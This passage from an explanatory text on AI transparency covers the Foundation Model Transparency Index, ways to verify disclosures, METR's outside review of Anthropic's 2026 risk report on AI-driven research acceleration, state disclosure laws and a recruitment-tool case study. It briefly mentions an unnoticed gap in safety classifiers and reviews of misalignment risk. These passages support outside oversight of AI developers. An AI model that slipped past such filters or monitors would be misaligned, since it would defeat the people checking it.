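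The argument doesn't extend to language or images, where no readable model performs nearly as well as the opaque ones. This limits what the bank gains from a simple formula. If the bank took Ms Novak's income from the statement reader instead of her application, the formula would still be readable, but one of its inputs would come from a neural network with billions of parameters.

Readable models also have to be tested for whether they help people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's inputs and weights were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its advice any more closely, and they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because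 the extra numbers distracted them from what was unusual about an apartment. A loan officer who can see the bank's whole formula could miss an unusual application in the same way, so the bank might do better to flag unusual applications first and let her consult the formula afterwards.

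## Checking whether published disclosures are complete and accurate

Most people who read about an AI system can't run it, so they depend on what its provider has published. The software company's model card would be incomplete if it gave no error rate for applicants over 65, and complete but inaccurate if it gave a rate of 8% when the true rate was 12%.

A reader can check whether a document is complete by comparing it with a list of what it should contain. Checking accuracy requires something from outside the document, such as the test data, the model or a person who witnessed the work. Completeness is much easier to check, so most attempts to measure transparency measure only that. The study of Hugging Face model cards, for example, recorded which sections developers had filled in but did not check whether what they wrote was true.

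### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most thorough check on completeness is an annual index of the companies that develop base models, or "foundation models" as the index calls them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover three domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Average score | Lowest and highest |
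|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Sources of training data, pay of data workers, computing power, energy use | 9.2 (27%) | 0 and 34 |
| Model | 30 | Size and design, abilities, risks, safeguards, change log | 13.8 (46%) | 5 and 28 |
| Downstream | 36 | Number and type of users, usage rules, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | 17.8 (49%) | 7 and 33 |

Nearly all of the index concerns process or organisational transparency. One indicator covers whether a company has named the model its own is derived from, which Cursor failed to do when it launched Composer 2. The indicator closest to explainability covers whether users can see the text a model generates before giving its answer.

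Each indicator has a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good answer. The wording can greatly change what a company must disclose. In 2023 and 2024, a company earned the point for the capabilities indicator with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, so phrases as broad as "text generation" could count. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had optimised in post-training, the later stage that adapts a general model to particular tasks. "Our model writes and summarises text" would now fail, but "We trained it to write database queries and answer questions about long contracts" should pass because a customer could learn something from it.

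The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers used public documents to write reports on six others: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

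Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to start disputing its scores. On average, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their final scores were 9.71 points higher than their first ones.

Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs also did well, while seven companies scored between 26 and 46. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and the effects of that use. IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, while OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic satisfied at most three each, and Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none.

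Companies were more willing to publish test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, so this omission makes it hard to know how well the published results measure its ability.

A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact itself. For example, a company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, and the researchers award the point if it admits this and names the supplier that does know. The rule is fair and rewards the same honesty as writing "unknown" in a bill of materials, but a report with a very high score can still have gaps. A point also doesn't show that the information is accurate, because someone scoring a report can see that it includes a figure for energy use but not whether the figure is right.

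### Whether companies became more secretive

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the university's announcement of the results, treats the latest drop as a decline in transparency. The averages are weak evidence for that, because the researchers changed both the questions and the set of companies they scored.

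Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the other 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many, including the one on capabilities, became stricter, so a company could have published the same information in both years and still lost points.

The index also covered four companies for the first time. Its website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives their scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The rest comes from the new indicators, the departure of five companies scored in 2024, and any real change in what companies disclose.

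Some changes in disclosure were real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Participation also fell from 74% of the companies contacted to 30%, a drop that changes to the indicators cannot fully explain. IBM and Writer, however, improved their scores under the stricter rules.

Companies that write their own reports score much higher, partly because they can use the reports to disclose new information. The published results imply an average of about 55 for the seven companies that did so and at most 25 for the other six. In 2024, when the researchers first asked for such reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of that year's rise in scores.

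Outsiders also overlook public information. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the researchers used an AI agent as well as searching themselves. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and for eight it missed information they had found. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so an expert still had to check everything. A company can therefore miss a point either because it disclosed nothing or because nobody found what it disclosed.

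Companies that volunteer may be more open than others. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five, which suggests that the effect of taking part varies widely between companies.

No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues' paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, describes the 2025 results, which are now old because they concern models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The index is still useful as a list of questions, and anyone who doubts a score can read the underlying company reports in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

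### Why open weights are not the same as transparency

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. A company that releases them lets anyone run, test and alter the model. The weights don't show what data the company used, who labelled it or which tests the model failed, although people often call such a model "open". If the specialist firm in the loan example put its statement reader online, an auditor could discover through testing that it mistakes irregular wages for other income, but not that the labelling staff had eight seconds for each payment.

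In the index, releasing a model's weights earns one point out of 100. The five companies that released theirs averaged about 50 points, compared with 35 for the other eight. Among those five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Without IBM, the other four averaged about 39. Writer did not release its weights but was among the three most transparent companies.

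Open weights are more useful for checking whether disclosures are accurate than whether they are complete. If a developer reports a test score and publishes the code and prompts it used, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on the released model and check the score.

### Four ways to check accuracy

When a model's weights are private, a reader has to ask how anyone checked a claim about it. Suppose the software company claims that its model wrongly refuses 8% of good applicants. The table lists four possible answers, from weakest to strongest.

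| Form of checking | What happens | How the claim could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company states the figure | It made a mistake, or reported the best of several tests |
| Certification | An outside body confirms that the company's procedures meet a standard | The body never looked at this figure |
| Audit with access | An auditor repeats the test on the company's model and data | The company limited what the auditor could see or publish |
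| Automatic records | Software logs every test as it runs and stores the log where the company can't alter it | The log omits whatever nobody set it to record |

Providers usually vouch for their own disclosures. Under the AI Act, this is true even of the technical file for a credit-scoring system, because the provider assesses its own system. Certification brings in an outside assessor, who often examines the organisation more than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a company could be correctly certified and still publish a wrong error rate.

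Automatic records are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or choice of what to report. The log would include any failed fairness tests that the company left out of its report. But it would not show whether the people in the test data resembled the bank's applicants, so an auditor would still need to interpret it. If the company can edit the log, the log is no more reliable than self-declaration.

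### What METR found at Anthropic

A 2026 dispute over one number shows how much an outsider with access can add to a company's own disclosures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is a long self-declaration about the dangers of its models. One section covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters because faster research might produce new abilities sooner than the safeguards against them.

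Self-declarations can be candid. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, called classifiers, had an eleven-month gap it hadn't noticed earlier. Its previous assurances about those safeguards had therefore been too optimistic, though no one had lied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed how much Anthropic had revealed, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it" (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), and readers of any self-declaration have to make a similar assumption.

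Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the public claim that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used it. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

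*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the published report differed from the private version, which the evaluation organisation METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

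The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so calling it false would be unfair. But it understated the acceleration, because readers would have assumed a comfortable distance from the threshold when there was hardly any. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

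METR's reviewers could reach this conclusion because they were also doing a much larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The reviewers interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

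The investigators also saw test scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them. Outsiders normally see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Different ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. This estimate doesn't by itself show that the August claim was too low, because it covers a later date and measures how fast models improved, not how fast research went. The comparison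 with the private report is better evidence that the claim was too low.

Access also helped METR judge how much weight to give each kind of evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. A company could publish that figure as an accurate record of its staff's beliefs, but it would be a very poor guide to how fast the models improve. METR treated it as loose evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its review of the company's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

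### What readers still could not check

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted a majority of the supporting evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival companies move faster.

This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, and anyone worried about a race between AI companies should take it seriously. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

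Readers can examine the benchmark analysis and disagree with its assumptions, but they can't examine much of the evidence METR used to separate the effect of AI from other causes. They therefore have to take on trust its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

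METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

A lack of redactions is not always reassuring. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's earlier October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the whole review. The November assessment was heavily redacted but told the public more, because it went beyond Anthropic's own account.

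Even then, Anthropic controlled the access. It could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. METR published an unwelcome finding anyway, which counts in its favour, but a system of outside checks shouldn't rely on every evaluator doing the same.

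### Penalties and compulsory audits

Laws can penalise false disclosures and require outside checks. California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. It also prohibits large developers from misstating whether they are following their own published safety framework. Large developers can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making a false statement, failing to produce a required document or failing to follow their framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

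New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold in both laws, so the investigation and publicity would probably worry a company more than the fine.

These penalties work best against plain falsehoods and missing documents. They would do little about a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2", which was consistent with the company's central estimate. California also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is sensible, since companies might otherwise say as little as possible about uncertain risks, but it leaves a lot of room for favourable wording. An attorney general would also have to find out what the company knew, which usually requires a whistleblower, a leak or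 an audit.

An Illinois law signed in July is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. These developers will then no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite anyone. METR's experience suggests checking whether the first auditors could examine unreleased models and how much of their evidence was made public.

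These state laws don't cover the bank's scoring model, but under the AI Act authorities can fine a company for giving them incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, though only if it was given in reply to a request. The fine can be up to €7.5 million or 1% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower).

### A reader's checklist

These questions apply to any disclosure, from a two-page model card to a 186-page risk report:

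1. Which version of the system does it describe, and is that the version in use?
2. What did you expect to find that isn't there? Write your list of questions before you start reading, because a well-organised document makes its own omissions hard to notice.
3. Is each claim specific enough to be wrong? "We test thoroughly" isn't.
4. Who checked the claim, and did they check the figure itself or only the company's procedures?
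5. What could the outside reviewer see, who paid for the review, and who could change or block the text?
6. What did the company remove, and do the conclusions depend on it?
7. Could the company have described the same evidence in a less flattering way? Look for the range around each figure and its distance from any threshold.
8. What would happen to the company if the claim turned out to be false, and who would find out?

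## A worked case: a recruitment tool shared by two organisations

The bank and Ms Novak are invented, so their records contain whatever the example needs. In a real case, some records turn out not to exist. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a municipality that was considering a commercial AI tool for interviewing and scoring job applicants. They asked what each person involved would need to know and whether that person could find it out.

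Under the AI Act, the municipality would be the deployer and the tool's supplier would be the provider. The municipality commissioned an assessment before adopting the tool. The assessors held more than ten hours of individual interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the supplier's representatives, and read both organisations' documents. They then drew a diagram of each organisation's process, showing what information exists at each point and which steps change it, and checked the diagrams with the interviewees.

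The case covers one site, where the tool was not yet in use, so the findings about the combined process are predictions from the diagrams. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025), by the same researchers, uses such diagrams to look for bias in a different recruitment process. This suggests that the method works elsewhere but doesn't confirm the findings here. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that earned a fee for the assessment, which is a reason for caution about how useful the method is. It is less of a reason to doubt the gaps the assessors found, because both organisations later acted on them.

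### How the two processes fit together

The municipality recruits for senior posts from a *requirement profile*, a document that lists the competencies the job needs. Its process has eight steps:

1. The candidate submits a CV.
2. A recruiter scores it on a four-point scale.
3. The hiring manager scores it separately.
4. The two meet and choose a shortlist.
5. An outside firm gives the shortlisted candidates a personality test.
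6. The recruiter and hiring manager interview them about their competencies.
7. The recruiter checks references and credentials.
8. The hiring manager makes the final choice.

The supplier's tool first rejects anyone who lacks a mandatory requirement. A chat program then interviews the remaining candidates, but it only records their answers. Separate programs score the answers one question at a time, using fixed rules for simple questions and language models for the others. The tool multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the candidates. For a minority of candidates, outside human assessors score the answers instead of the programs.

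An *interview template* joins the two processes. The municipality and the supplier write it together from the requirement profile, and it sets the questions, the scoring methods and the weights:

vacancy → requirement profile → interview template → questions, scores and weights

The researchers compared three ways of combining the tool with the municipality's process:

| Version | What the tool takes over | What people still do |
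|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Receiving applications and rejecting people who lack a mandatory requirement | Score everyone else, then hold the selection meeting |
| Assessment | Also the two separate scores | Hold the selection meeting, using the tool's ranking |
| Full | Also the selection meeting | Test and interview only the top-ranked candidates |

In the full version, the tool rejects everyone below a certain rank, and no recruiter looks at them. The software is identical in all three versions, so a candidate can't learn from the supplier's documents how much the tool's score mattered.

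### What it takes to answer a question

Brännström and colleagues consider a process transparent to people in a given role to the degree that they can get answers to their legitimate questions. A question is legitimate if it follows from their rights or duties. For example, a candidate has the right to contest an unfair decision, so she needs to know what it was based on. The researchers listed 24 questions for five roles: the candidate, the recruiter, the hiring manager, the HR manager and the appeals assessor, who reviews contested decisions.

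In their notation, a role has three parts:

R = ⟨Q, S, V⟩

*Q* is the set of legitimate questions. *S* is what people in the role know about how the process works, and *V* is what they can see of an actual run, such as one candidate's answers and scores. The researchers compare *S* to a manual and *V* to a wall of gauges. People need the manual to interpret the gauges, but it doesn't contain the current readings.

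They write a question as the set of its possible answers:

Was the CV used in scoring? = {the CV feeds into the score ; it does not}

Who scored the candidate? = {the scoring programs ; a human assessor}

Someone in a given role can settle a question if what they know fits only one of these answers. The supplier's diagram shows no path from the CV to the score, so *S* is enough to settle the question about the CV. But the diagram shows both routes to a score, so nobody can tell from it who scored a particular candidate without *V*, the record of that candidate's run.

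The process is transparent to a role if people in that role can answer all their questions about how the process works from *S* and all their questions about particular runs from *V*. This definition is all or nothing, so the researchers also grade each question as answerable, partly answerable or blocked. The grades are more useful because no role in the case could fully answer all its questions.

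The definition deliberately leaves out understanding. A question counts as answerable even if the answer is a table of scores that the candidate can't interpret, and the researchers did not test whether anyone understood the answers. They reason, correctly, that information has to exist before anyone can explain it well. But a municipality that only provided the information could satisfy the definition while its recruiters misread the scores. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of guiding questions on complying with the AI Act, treats understanding as a separate task. It asks providers how they verify that recruiters interpret the output correctly, for instance through surveys once the tool is in use.

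### The rejected candidate's questions

Suppose the municipality adopts the tool and rejects a candidate, who asks five questions:

| Question | Kind of transparency | Who holds the answer | Where it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What criteria applied? | Process | The municipality, in the requirement profile; both organisations, in the template | She sees the questions and her total score, but not her score on each question |
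| Was my CV used in scoring? | Process | The supplier for the tool, the municipality for its own steps | Each can answer only for its own part |
| Did a person or a machine score me? | Explainability, and organisational transparency about who employs the person | The supplier | The tool's output doesn't show it |
| What would have changed my result? | Explainability | The supplier for the score, the municipality for the decision | The tool has no function for trying a different answer |
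| What decided the final choice? | Explainability, applied to a human decision | The recruiter and the hiring manager | Nobody formally records the grounds |

The researchers rate the question about criteria as only partly answerable for her in every version, including the municipality's process without the tool. The municipality could largely fix this by sending her the requirement profile and the weights with her result.

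The supplier can truthfully answer the question about her CV by saying that its tool ignores CVs, because the developers excluded them by design. But in the minimal version, the recruiter and hiring manager would still score her CV after the tool had let her through. "We don't use your CV" would then be true of the tool but not of the whole process, so she could get a wrong answer without either organisation lying to her.

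To find out what would have changed her result, she needs something like the counterfactual explanation in Ms Novak's letter. Suppose the template has four questions with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and she scores 8, 4, 7 and 9 out of 10:

(0.4 × 8) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 7) + (0.1 × 9) = 6.7

In the full version, suppose she needed 7.2 to reach the interview. If a better second answer had scored 6 instead of 4, her total would have been 7.3. The supplier could check this by running the new answer through the scoring program. The other three scores would stay the same, because the programs score each answer separately.

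None of this works if an assessor scored her. An assessor reads the whole interview, so a better second answer might also have raised the other scores, and asking the same assessor to score it again wouldn't be a fair test. Even a reliable answer about the score would be incomplete here, because the selection meeting could have rejected her with a score of 7.3.

Who or what decided the outcome depends on how far she got, and the municipality can tell her that in every version. If she fell below the threshold in the full version, the tool's ranking decided it. If she was in the last group, the hiring manager chose someone else and should be able to say why. If the people at the selection meeting rejected her, their reasons may exist only in their memories and personal notes.

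### A score that does not show who gave it

The supplier's documentation describes when the tool sends a candidate to a human assessor. The system contains information on whether this happened, but neither the recruiter's screen nor the candidate's result shows it.

Candidates, the people most affected, may not know there is anything to ask. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026), draws on interviews with two municipal employees who had used the tool as candidates elsewhere. They knew that AI would interview and evaluate them, but not that the chat program was separate from the scoring programs. Nobody tells candidates that a person might score them, either. Two people are a very small sample, and other candidates may have understood the tool better.

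The missing information matters because the two kinds of score mean different things. The scoring programs receive one answer at a time, after translation has removed some clues in the candidate's spelling and grammar. An assessor can pick up many more clues about her background. The supplier's tests detected no bias by gender or ethnicity in its most used scoring models, but Brännström and colleagues found that neither its tests nor its risk management fully covered the assessors. A candidate worried about discrimination could therefore get an accurate test report on the scoring models even though an assessor had scored her.

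Brännström and colleagues show how this could defeat an appeal. A candidate gives hostile answers to questions 3 and 4 and scores zero on both. Her answers to questions 5 to 20 show great competence, but they all get low scores too. If the programs scored her, her hostility can't have affected the later scores, so something else must have gone wrong. If a person scored her, the hostility is a likely cause, and the appeals assessor has to decide whether it was fair to let it affect those scores. The assessor can see every answer and every score but can't tell whether the programs or a person scored her.

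The fix is to label every result with whether the programs or an assessor produced the score and, if it was an assessor, which company employs them. The recruiter and the candidate should both see the label, and the municipality should keep it with the file. After the assessment, the supplier had to disclose which candidates its assessors had scored. The label should also explain that assessors read the whole interview, because a recruiter who sees "scored by a person" might assume the score is more reliable. The label won't explain a low score from a language model, since the supplier's diagram shows nothing between a free-text answer and its score.

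### A meeting that leaves no record

The recruiter and the hiring manager bring their deliberately rough scores to the selection meeting, along with their impressions of the candidates, which matter more. They leave with a shortlist, but nobody formally records why they chose some candidates over others.

AI had nothing to do with this gap. Even without the tool, missing records limited the answers to eight of the 24 questions. The table shows how the researchers graded some of the questions before the tool and in two of the versions:

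| Role and question | Before the tool | Minimal | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Answerable | Partly |
| Hiring manager: can I justify this candidate over the others? | Answerable | Answerable | Partly |
| HR manager: how was this decision reached, going by the records? | Blocked | Blocked | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: did people follow the procedure, going by the records? | Blocked | Blocked | Partly |
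| HR manager: which steps touch personal data, and can I trace it? | Answerable | Answerable | Blocked |

In the assessment version, the tool would improve the records but weaken people's grounds for a decision. Its scores stay on file, so the HR manager could reconstruct part of a choice that now leaves almost no trace. But recruiters who no longer score the applications have less to say when asked to justify a choice. They would also find it easiest to accept the ranking, since overriding it means reading each candidate's answers, and the tool doesn't let them change a score. The last row gets worse because the outside assessors handle candidates' personal data without the municipality knowing when.

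The municipality can repair the gap by writing a few lines about each candidate before the next step begins:

> Candidate 14 was not shortlisted. The recruiter's score was 3 and the hiring manager's was 2. The main reason was requirement 4, managing a budget. She has managed €200,000, and everyone on the shortlist has managed at least €2 million. The recruiter disagreed because the candidate has led a larger team than anyone on the shortlist.

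This would answer most of what a rejected candidate wants to know, and it would take about two minutes to write. It records the disagreement as well as the result, which helps an appeals assessor see that the decision was close.

A record can also hide the real reason for a decision. Brännström and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who lets friends through more easily. The diagram shows a selection meeting, but the friends bypass it. Such a manager could write down a respectable reason for choosing each friend. But because the reason is written down, an appeals assessor could compare it with the other candidates' files, and would notice if the friend had managed a smaller budget than candidate 14.

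The municipality introduced new logging routines for informal decisions. In interviews three months after the assessment, its staff also described new formal checkpoints in the hiring process. Nobody has reported whether rejected candidates now get better answers.

### Whether one kind of transparency can replace another

The candidate's question about her CV shows that one kind of transparency can sometimes answer a question that seems to call for another. She asked about her own score, and a general description of the tool answered her question because the tool treats every candidate's CV in the same way. A process record can settle a question about one person when the process makes the answer the same for everyone. She can't use it to find out who scored her, because the process allows two possibilities.

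Even the successful replacement of an individual explanation depends on the process description being true. The tool's developers report that it ignores CVs, but a software fault could make that false for some candidates. Process records describe how a system should work, so they can replace an individual explanation only as far as someone has checked that the system works that way.

Organisational transparency is harder to replace in this case. Even if the candidate received a perfect explanation of her score, including the fact that a person gave it, she wouldn't know which company employed that person, where it was based or what it did with her interview. She might not learn this from the supplier's design documents either, because they can describe a "human fallback" without naming the firm that provides it. Knowing the firm's name, however, wouldn't help her understand how any score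 was reached.

People usually ask for explanations, so it matters whether an explanation can replace a process record. Selbst and Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that explaining a rule doesn't justify it. Suppose the template gives a weight of 0.3 to a question about how often candidates have changed jobs. The municipality could tell a candidate how many points she lost for having had five jobs. She would fully understand the rule but might still want to know why changing jobs should count at all.

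Selbst and Barocas distinguish models whose rules people can't understand from models whose rules people can understand but can't see a reason for. Explanations address the first problem. People then tend to judge by intuition whether a rule is reasonable, which works when the rule is obviously good or bad. One model that predicted pneumonia deaths had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Doctors could see that this was wrong, because asthma patients did better only as a result of faster and more intensive treatment. If the model had instead linked skin cancer to lower risk, even an expert might not have known whether the link was a mistake or a discovery.

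Selbst and Barocas want records of how the developers arrived at rules like that: what they were trying to predict, which data and alternatives they considered, what constraints they worked under, and how the organisation uses the output. They imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses more Black applicants than others. If a court asks why the data is relevant, the engineer can only reply that it predicts default. But the records might show that her team tested the model without the data and found a wider racial gap. This wouldn't necessarily justify the model, but a judge ought to know it, and no explanation of an individual refusal would reveal it.

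The argument exposes an omission in the municipal study. None of the candidate's questions on the researchers' list is about why the criteria are what they are. The municipality could answer everything on the list and still leave her unable to challenge a bad criterion. The definition lets anyone add a question to *Q*, but it can't show that one is missing. The diagrams wouldn't help much either, because they show that the template comes from the requirement profile, but not who thought job changes mattered or what evidence they had.

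Process records can't reveal an error in one person's case. Suppose the translation step turns "I supervised twelve nurses" into "twelve nurses supervised me", and the candidate loses points for lack of experience. This could happen even if the requirement profile was sensible, the weights were well chosen, the tests were thorough and the supplier had published an accurate error rate for its translations. The candidate would have to see her translated answer to discover that it was wrong.

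*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) therefore argues that people need an individual right to contest decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. *Binary Governance* (Kaminski, 2019) identified three concerns behind calls to regulate algorithms: respect for the people affected, the legitimacy of the reasoning, and the prevention of problems such as error and bias. It concluded that no single approach could deal with all three.

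Selbst and Barocas would probably accept much of this. They call explanations necessary but not sufficient, and they admit that documentation won't solve every problem. Their argument is supported by a weakness in individual appeals. If the question about job changes mostly excludes women who have moved for a partner's work, each of them sees only her own rejection, and few will appeal. To find the pattern, someone has to examine the template's design and the results for all applicants.

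The two sets of records are more useful if they refer to each other. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* proposes that organisations produce "multi-layered explanations" from the impact assessments that data protection law already requires. These explanations connect the account of a whole system with the individual's right to information. The municipality could give the candidate her translated answers, her score on each question and the version number of the template. The file for that version would state who chose each question and weight, and why. An appeals assessor could then tell whether the problem was the rule itself or how someone had applied it.
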